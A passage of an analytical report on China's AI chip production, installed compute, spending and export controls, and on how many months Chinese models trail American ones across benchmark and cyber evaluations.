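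*China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, forecast almost the same gap. It also pointed out that Huawei's next chip would be less powerful than the one already on sale, and suggested that Chinese factories might be struggling to make good chips in volume. Epoch AI's account supports this. Many of Huawei's older chips contained silicon from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. A large piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect than a small one, so Huawei probably shrank the design to get more working chips from SMIC's less mature process.

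The gap is smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's Ascend 950 costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 would do about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar. The two chips may be equal per dollar in memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch stored data. Bandwidth often matters more than calculating speed when a model is generating an answer, so Huawei's chips are more competitive for serving users than for training.

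Huawei's programming tools, however, are still years behind Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

Huawei has responded by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, and Huawei plans a system of 8,192 for late 2026. Epoch AI considers connecting chips the area where Huawei is most competitive. But in the larger system, data travelling between distant chips has to share crowded connections, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much this slows the work.

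### What Huawei will produce in 2026

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into a common unit. The usual method, explained in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, is to divide a chip's peak calculating speed by that of a reference chip such as the H100. B300-equivalents use the B300 as the reference. A B300 is 6.75 times as fast as an Ascend 950, so a million Ascend 950s equal about 148,000 B300-equivalents.

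The Institute for Progress, the Washington think tank, estimates that Huawei will produce 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026 and the United States about 6.89 million. Huawei's share of the American figure is therefore:

62,000 ÷ 6,890,000 = 0.9 percent

160,000 ÷ 6,890,000 = 2.3 percent

Feith, who cited the estimate in his Senate testimony, rounds it to 1 to 2 percent. "American" production must mostly mean chips that American companies design, because, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. The Chinese figure covers Huawei alone. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are making more of their own AI chips, so China's total output is somewhat higher.

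Epoch AI has a larger estimate for Huawei. It expects the company to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would then provide 3.8 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range.

The Institute for Progress and Epoch AI agree about American output but disagree about Huawei's. Epoch AI's chip speeds imply that one B300 is worth about 3.4 H100s. At that rate, the institute's American total equals about 23 million H100s, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei equals about 260,000 B300s, well above the top of the institute's range.

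Memory is one likely reason the estimates differ. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build by stacking memory chips. Chinese companies make little of it. Before Washington restricted sales in December 2024, they had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, and Epoch AI includes the chips Huawei can build from what remains. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips in Epoch AI's estimate, about 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, 750,000 use a slower kind that Chinese factories can supply, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. An estimate that leaves out some of the chips with foreign or slower memory would be much lower.

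Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make chips equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding fast and raised $8.6 billion on the Shanghai stock exchange in July 2026, according to Choyleva. Under Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would still be only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

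Forecasts of Huawei's production have been badly wrong before. In December 2025, CFR treated 800,000 chips as a very aggressive assumption for that year, double the highest public estimate, but Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. An error that large matters for studying Huawei but barely changes the comparison with Nvidia, because doubling 1 or 4 percent still gives a small share.

### Progress on lithography

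Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI expects the weaker performance of each chip to matter more by about 2028. Chip performance depends largely on lithography, the use of light to print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China.

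SMIC relies instead on imported deep ultraviolet (DUV) light machines, which print coarser patterns. It can print finer ones by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure slows production and raises costs. SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips will use.

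In late July 2026, a little-known state-backed company in Shanghai reportedly began producing China's first domestically developed immersion DUV machines. Choyleva considers this more consequential than any recent Chinese AI model. She adds that the machines have yet to be shown to be precise, fast and reliable enough for commercial factories.

Even if the domestic machines work, they will do the same job as machines SMIC already has. Their main value would be as insurance against losing access to foreign equipment. China still buys huge amounts of chipmaking equipment from American, Dutch and Japanese firms, and Congress is considering a bill to press allies to restrict those sales. A working domestic machine would also help SMIC expand. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that SMIC aims to increase its most advanced production fivefold over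 two years, to 100,000 wafers (the discs from which chips are cut) a month, although far fewer of the chips on each wafer work than at TSMC.

Denser chips would require EUV, and Epoch AI does not expect a Chinese EUV machine to be ready before 2030. Huawei plans to get around this limit by stacking layers of circuits. The first Ascend chip to use this technique is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia is expected to do the same with much denser layers.

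### The compute already in China

China looks much stronger in installed compute than in yearly chip output, because installed compute includes years of imported chips. Epoch AI's latest estimate, from October 2026 in *Geopolitics of AI*, is that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

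Another calculation gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled chips, which made up about a third of China's compute through 2025, were equivalent to about 660,000 H100s. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million. Stanford puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China's share would be about 12 percent. The two results may not be independent, however, because the Stanford total may be based on Epoch AI's data.

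Smuggling also makes the share very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled. With everything else held constant, that range puts China's share anywhere from about 9 to 17 percent. Trade records support the claim that large quantities got through. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

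Counts of individual data centres probably understate China's computing power. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its figures for Chinese AI clusters include only systems that researchers have verified, and should be read as a minimum. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's data to put China at about 11 percent of world AI compute, measured in gigawatts. Measuring by electricity overstates the computing power of a country that depends on less efficient chips, because they use more power for the same work.

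Chinese officials publish growth rates instead of shares of world computing power. Tang reports that Jiang Yi, the spokesperson for the planning agency (NDRC), said China's "intelligent computing power", meaning capacity suited to AI, was 2.8 times as large at the end of June 2026 as a year earlier. Stanford finds that world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the world kept to that pace and the two measures are comparable, China's share shrank slightly over the year.

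Jiang also announced that China's first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 cards (individual AI processors) had begun operating. Jiang did not name the chip, but if the cards match the average Ascend of 2026, the cluster has computing power equal to about 59,000 H100s. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000, which Epoch AI puts at 7 percent of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By the same calculation, the new cluster would have about 5 percent of Colossus 2's computing power.

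The cluster may matter more as evidence that Chinese engineers can make 100,000 domestic chips work together. Successfully training a leading model on it would be better evidence of that than the start of operations.

American licensing decisions could change China's stock of AI chips faster than Huawei's production can. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began case-by-case reviews of sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind the B300's successors. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the policy could allow up to a million of them. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so a million would have provided more computing power than Huawei's entire output for the year.

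By April, none had arrived. Feith suspects that Beijing's resistance was partly responsible, because some officials may want Chinese laboratories to depend on Huawei. 吳 (2026) reports in *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告：中國自製晶片難滿足軍方需求 仍求輝達AI晶片* that Nvidia announced in November that it would stop shipping its approved chips of that generation to China. Nvidia said export controls had largely forced it out of China's AI data centre market.

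### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries' data centres. In October 2023 the United States barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were for an entity headquartered in China, but the rule didn't expressly cover renting. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's top importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

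Chinese firms could apparently also buy chips abroad. Feith told the Senate that a gap in the rules from May 2025 seems to have let their subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia buy servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The White House had said China should not have these chips. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that such sales needed a licence.

National shares are a poor measure of the compute that Chinese companies use abroad. When chips are counted by location, a chip in Malaysia counts towards Malaysia's share even if all its customers are Chinese. Counting by owner does not solve the problem, because most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. China's 10 percent share therefore covers only the compute inside the country, and Chinese companies have had access to more.

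In its annual report of 18 November 2026, the USCC told Congress that Chinese companies had accessed Nvidia's chips remotely through data centres in Malaysia and other countries. The commission was concerned mainly with military demand for the chips. According to UA.News' *US Commission* (2026), it also found that Huawei and Cambricon still trail Nvidia and AMD, and that China has not solved its problems in making logic chips, memory and chipmaking equipment or matched Nvidia's software. It called the resulting gap in compute considerable and attributed it mainly to export controls. These findings all agree with Epoch AI's, though the commission may have drawn on some of the same research.

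Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security had released a rule on remote access. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out its main terms:

- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".
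- Data centres that already provide this much must get a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect, or by about mid-February 2027.
- Most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company that reports its transactions.
- Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt if the company files a notice.

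The threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is plenty for a start-up to adapt an existing model but far too little to train a frontier one. The limit applies to a single data centre or several that share work, so a large Chinese company might stay under it by renting a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected operators. This would be awkward for training but could work for serving customers.

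Officials will judge each application individually, so the rule is not a ban. It also depends on data centres in other countries finding out who ultimately owns their customers. The bureau says renting to Chinese firms has been illegal since 2023, a position that surprised many of the companies involved. If the rule works, Chinese laboratories will lose compute that was never counted in China's total, so the national figures could keep rising while the laboratories have less to use. Zhipu's delayed releases may be an early sign of this loss.

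### Whether cheap electricity makes up for weaker chips

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Less efficient chips are a smaller handicap where power is plentiful, because an operator can run more of them to do the same work. Huawei's strategy of connecting large numbers of weaker chips depends on plentiful power.

Horinger runs the equivalent of 81,000 H100s on 170 megawatts, not counting cooling, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, running every chip Huawei makes in 2026 would take about 1.8 gigawatts. Matching Nvidia's output for the year with Ascends would take about 48 gigawatts, which is a lot even for China, though its grid could perhaps supply it in time. Chip supply is a much tighter limit than power, because matching Nvidia would also take about 39 million Ascends,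 26 times as many as Huawei is expected to make.

Qian also doubts that electricity can replace missing chips. She adds that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply, so much less is available for AI than the national total suggests. Her point that China generates less electricity per person than the United States matters less, because data centres don't need electricity in proportion to population.

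The argument from electricity is stronger for the 2030s. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, gave China a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, because by then China might have EUV machines and American data centres might be short of power. This is one person's forecast. Its reasoning is sound, since electricity becomes an advantage once a country has more chips than its rival can power, but it depends on China solving its problems with lithography and memory and on American companies failing to build enough power plants.

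### How the spending gap depends on what is counted

The United States outspends China on AI by 23 to 1 or by less than 4 to 1, depending on what one includes.

| What is counted | Year | China | United States | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies | 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion | 4% |
| Capital spending by large technology firms | 2026 | – | – | About 12.5% |
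| All AI-related spending | 2026 | $220 billion | $840 billion | 26% |

The figures for private investment come from Stanford's AI Index, as summarised by China Innovation Watch. They mainly measure how much investors have put into companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and they leave out money from the state and from the profits of large technology companies, two of China's main sources.

Large firms' capital spending on data centres, chips and other equipment is a good measure for the United States, where a few companies do most of the building. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This measure is less suitable for China, where state telecommunications companies and local governments build many of the data centres.

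A research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, tried to include all spending. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* reports the team's estimate of $160 billion in capital spending by Chinese firms and others, plus $60 billion for training and running models. This is the best of the three measures of total effort, but it may count some money twice. When a laboratory rents chips, its fee helps pay for equipment that the cloud company has already recorded as capital spending. If the team included both, the totals are too high, and the ratio could be too high or too low.

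China's spending is about a quarter of the United States', but it buys less than a quarter as much compute. If all the money went on AI chips, and China got 3.4 times less compute for each dollar, as Epoch AI's prices suggest, China would add about 8 percent as much compute as the United States. In practice, much of the money is not spent on AI chips. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, which is less than a tenth of the $160 billion. The rest pays for other companies' chips, and for buildings, power equipment and networks, many of which cost less in China than in the United States. Spending is therefore a poor guide to compute, although it shows how seriously Chinese companies and officials take AI.

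### State funds and the effect on growth

Government investment funds, known as guidance funds, are the largest item missing from the private investment figures. They put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, an average of $7.7 billion a year. Adding that average to China's private investment of $12.4 billion in 2025 would cut the American lead from 23 times to about 14 times. If the funds had invested the full $184 billion in the last ten of those years, the lead would still be about nine times.

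The $184 billion total also depends on what counts as an AI firm. If the definition is as broad as the one Beraja, Peng and colleagues used, a good part of the money went to businesses that have little to do with AI.

Beijing supports chipmakers separately. In a statement to a House of Representatives committee, Oxman (2026) cites a December 2025 Bloomberg report that China was preparing up to $70 billion in incentives for the chip industry. That is more than five times China's private AI investment for the year. However, the $70 billion was the upper limit of a plan, and the money would support many kinds of chips besides those for AI.

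State money matters more in China partly because AI companies there earn little. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together make about 10 percent of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. American labs can point to fast-growing sales when they ask investors for more money, while most Chinese labs have to rely on a parent company, the state or the stock market.

The China Finance 40 team finds an even wider gap in investment's effect on economic growth. It expects rising investment by large American cloud companies to add nearly 1.3 percentage points to US growth in 2026, while AI investment by all Chinese companies adds less than 0.4 points to China's. The comparison favours China because it includes every Chinese company but only the largest American ones. However, the American figure may be too high if the team did not subtract the cost of imported servers, which add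 to investment but not to domestic output.

These estimates count spending on building data centres and buying equipment. They leave out what firms gain from using AI, so a country could score highly on them even if its data centres were half empty. A Chinese factory that cuts its repair costs with a small model on an old chip adds almost nothing to AI investment, even though such savings are the kind of benefit AI Plus is supposed to produce.

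## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Chinese developers have much less compute than their American rivals, but most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models only three to eight months behind. The estimates vary because assessors test different models on different tasks. Some assessors compare Chinese models with American ones, while others compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights are private.

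### Counting back to a matching model

To express the gap in months, an assessor tests a Chinese model, finds the first American model that did as well on the same tests, and counts the time between them. If a Chinese model from June matches an American one from the previous December, the gap is six months.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka (2026) applied this method to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, although neither model had changed.

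A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops. Measurements taken just after a Chinese release will therefore show a smaller gap than those taken just before the next one.

American scores also rise in jumps, so the measured gap can depend on a single release. Suppose the best American score rises from 320 to 340 on 1 September, and a Chinese model scores 321 on 1 November. The first American model to reach 321 is the September one, so the gap is two months. If the Chinese model had scored one point lower, the gap would be counted from the release of the earlier American model, which may have come out in the spring. CAISI, the US government's testing office, also fits trend lines to each country's leading models, which makes its results depend less on any single release.

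### How CAISI arrived at eight months

On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested. V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. CAISI used nine benchmarks, or fixed sets of scored tasks, two of which were private. One was PortBench, which CAISI wrote and in which a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. The other was a restricted part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

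| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench (private) | Software | 78% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (private part) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% |
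| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% |

V4 was close to GPT-5.5, one of the best American models of the time, on six of the nine tests and far behind on the other three. The mathematics tests come from school competitions and no longer distinguish the leading models, which all score near 100 percent.

CAISI combines such results into one ability score with a method that psychologists developed for exams, called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question:

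probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*d* − *a*))

Here *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the task. When the two are equal, the model has a 50 percent chance of completing the task. CAISI's software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. Because the software estimates how hard each task is, CAISI can compare models that were given different tests. Its trend chart covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones.

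CAISI then converts ability into points. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so the lead is 460 points:

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are therefore about 14 times V4's. It should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time, and about 61 percent of the time on one that V4 solves one time in ten.

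The lead looks smaller in the table's percentages. On PortBench, for example, the odds of success at 78 percent are only 4.5 times the odds at 44 percent. This is partly because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, and tasks that both models always solve or always fail bring their overall percentages closer together.

A single ability score also hides the difference between V4's results in mathematics and in cybersecurity, so the weights matter. CAISI gives its five fields equal weight and divides each field's share equally among that field's tests. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have only one of the nine tests each, so each of those tests counts for a fifth of the total, while PortBench counts for a tenth. These are V4's three worst tests, and together they carry half the weight. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it did not pick them to make V4 look bad. But an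 assessor who cared mostly about science and mathematics could reasonably report a much smaller gap. CAISI's margin of error, 28 points either way for V4, does not account for the choice of weights.

### What the private tests add

DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek and CAISI disagree by six months about how far V4 trails American models, mainly because they used different tests.

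Private tests are valuable because a model's training data may include the questions and answers of a public test. Its developer may also have trained it on similar tasks to raise its score. V4's software results seem consistent with this, since it scored 74 percent on the public SWE-Bench Verified and only 44 percent on the private PortBench, while GPT-5.5 scored about the same on both.

However, GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored almost the same as V4, with 73 percent on the public test and 41 percent on the private one, PortBench. Opus 4.6 also did worse on PortBench, scoring 60 percent compared with 79 on the public test. PortBench may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. CAISI's results are good evidence that V4 is weaker than DeepSeek's chosen tests suggest, but they do little to show that DeepSeek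 trained it on the answers.

American companies also report flattering scores. SPAR (2026), a research programme on AI safety, compared 194 scores that developers had published with independent results for the same models and tests. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, and this gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese laboratories.

CAISI ran a similar evaluation of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. Zhipu placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level overall with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of about six months.

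The change from eight months to six is weak evidence that China was catching up. CAISI's nine tests for GLM-5.2 did not include the abstract puzzles on which V4 had done badly, and GLM-5.2 scored no better than V4 on PortBench.

### Objections to CAISI's result

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The article adds that CAISI's chart shows the American lead widening, while the independent Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shows it staying roughly constant.

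The suspicion is reasonable because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls. Outsiders cannot check its PortBench results, because the tasks have to stay unpublished to work as a private test. But they can download V4 and repeat the seven public tests. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain V4's low scores on other tests.

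If progress speeds up, the American lead can also widen in points while staying constant in months. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, driven by models that reason step by step. Models without this ability have improved by 6 points a year. A seven-month gap equals about 3.5 points at the slower rate and 8 at the faster one. CAISI says the American lead has tended to be roughly eight months.

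CAISI set the same token limits for every model, which may also put cheaper models at a disadvantage, because a customer who cares about cost could let them work for longer. V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. Cost matters more for deciding which model is the better purchase than for judging which is more capable, because extra time does not always help a model that is stuck.

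### Estimates for cybersecurity

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute compared open-weight models with closed ones on cyberattack skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It found that recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

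The lower end of the range comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a code, with five attempts allowed at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills to be similar to those of Opus 4.6.

The seven-month upper end comes from longer simulated attacks. In the main one, The Last Ones, a model has to take 32 steps through a corporate network of about 20 machines, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when it was released. The four-to-seven-month range therefore applies to the best open model, not to Chinese models in general.

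UK AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them. It also thinks its set-up slightly understates what open models can do, since it did not try to get the best performance from each one. Doing so might be affordable, since a full attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 at advertised prices.

A four-month lag also matters more when models improved sharply during those months. GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, but in April GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed some of the biggest gains in cyber ability the institute had seen. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 percent and Mythos Preview at 57 percent on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack.

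*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, 16 October 2026) finds that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This lag is at the upper end of the British range, but the institute and Epoch AI used different tests, so the later estimate does not show that the gap grew after July.

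The British and American offices tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. It did not gain the ability to run its own code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the top American models did so in 20 on average. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the top American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

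UK AISI and CAISI report these results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and call them preliminary. Their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 has a wide margin of error because it is based on ExploitBench alone. The 44-percentage-point difference is still too large to dismiss as chance. It shows that Kimi K3 was weak at developing attacks, but the model may not have been equally far behind in other work.

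### Stanford's 2.7 percent

Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent in March 2026. Caixin Global (2026) reported this result and described the gap as largely closed.

The 2.7 percent gap between the best American and Chinese models comes from Arena, a website where visitors see two anonymous answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, like those used in chess. The best American model had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7 percent of the Chinese model's rating.

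This percentage has no useful meaning, because Elo ratings have no natural zero. Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's rating without changing any prediction about which answer people will prefer, but the percentage gap would become 39 ÷ 2,464, or 1.6 percent. Subtracting 1,000 points would make it 8.4 percent.

Only the difference between the ratings matters. Leaving ties aside, the American model's chance of winning a comparison is:

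1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.56

Visitors to Arena would prefer the American model's answer over the Chinese model's about 56 percent of the time. This small lead suggests that the two are almost equally pleasant to use for ordinary requests. But Arena is a poor test of whether a model can finish a long programming job or find a security flaw, because both models may answer an easy question well and visitors may not notice a mistake in a difficult one.

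Arena results also supported the boldest headline about Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). This was an achievement in only one kind of work, and Kimi K3 did far worse on ExploitBench the same month.

Bloomberg Intelligence produced a similar percentage in October, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, another set of tests, and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. The ratio makes more sense than Stanford's because LiveBench scores have a meaningful zero, but it still depends on whether one counts successes or failures. If the scores are percentages of correct answers, DeepSeek's model gave about 3 percent fewer right answers and about 14 percent more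 wrong ones.

Two indexes from the same company can show very different percentage gaps. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8 percent lower than Claude Fable 5.2 on the Progress Index that Raschka used (337 points to 368), but 28 percent lower on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in late November (47 to 65). Tom's Hardware reports that the company had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up.

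### Why the estimates differ

The other main estimates of the gap are based on broad indexes and on the length of the tasks that models can finish. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. It also found an average gap of four months between open and closed models since January 2026.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put the gap between open and closed models at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used data from the research organisation METR, which rates models by the length of task they complete successfully half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The best closed models could do tasks that take experts 8 to 12 hours. Mozilla calculated that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open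 models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and the other estimates do not show the gap closing so steadily.

| Assessor | Date | Comparison | Tests | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | Chinese and American | Broad index | 7 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American | Nine benchmarks, two private | About 8 |
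| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed | Broad index | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American | Nine benchmarks, one private | About 6 |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open and closed | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed | Broad index | 3 |

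Much of the variation in the estimated gap comes from the kind of task tested. Chinese models tend to do best on familiar public tests and worse on cyberattacks and unfamiliar puzzles. They may also trail in visual reasoning. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were about seven months behind on a test with questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

The same test results can also give different lags in months, depending on the method. Epoch AI's four-month gap between open and closed models corresponds to 8 points on its index. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, American developers would take almost seven months to gain those 8 points. OpenAI took about eight months to gain that much between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Counting back to when American models had the same score can give a shorter lag because one exceptional release by any American company can add most of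 the points in a day.

Kimi K3 shows how quickly a ranking can go out of date. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world in July but ninth by September, as American companies released new models, according to the Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Early assessments also differed. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, an essay published soon after the model's release, calls it a true frontier model. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) estimated that it was at least four months behind, with six as his best guess, and expected it to do worse in practical use than on benchmarks. Moonshot's own results already gave some reason for caution, since Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks the company published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

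Comparing open models with closed ones only roughly measures the gap between China and the United States. The leading open models are Chinese, but the comparison leaves out the closed models that Chinese companies also make. Some of the gap may also exist because the models are open, not because they are Chinese. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind the leading closed models when its weights came out, by Raschka's count. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months ahead of Ergo.

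All these estimates cover models that developers have released or shown to testers, and laboratories may have stronger unreleased ones. If an American company used a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company released its own as soon as it was ready, the real gap would be three months longer than the published one. Chinese laboratories also hold models back, at least briefly. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so using the date of the weights instead of the announcement adds up to 11 days to the estimated gap.

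The gap is wider than any of these figures for a firm that wants to run a model on its own machines. Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 has at least 64 AI chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored about 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip about 23 points below.

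## What is known about AI in China's armed forces

The American lead in frontier models is a poor guide to what either country's armed forces can do with AI, because a military can do useful work with a year-old model, or buy the best one available and never get it working. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes a good deal about what it wants from AI but very little about how well its systems perform. Outsiders can read its doctrine, purchase notices and some contracts, and watch its parades and exercises.

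### "Intelligentized" warfare

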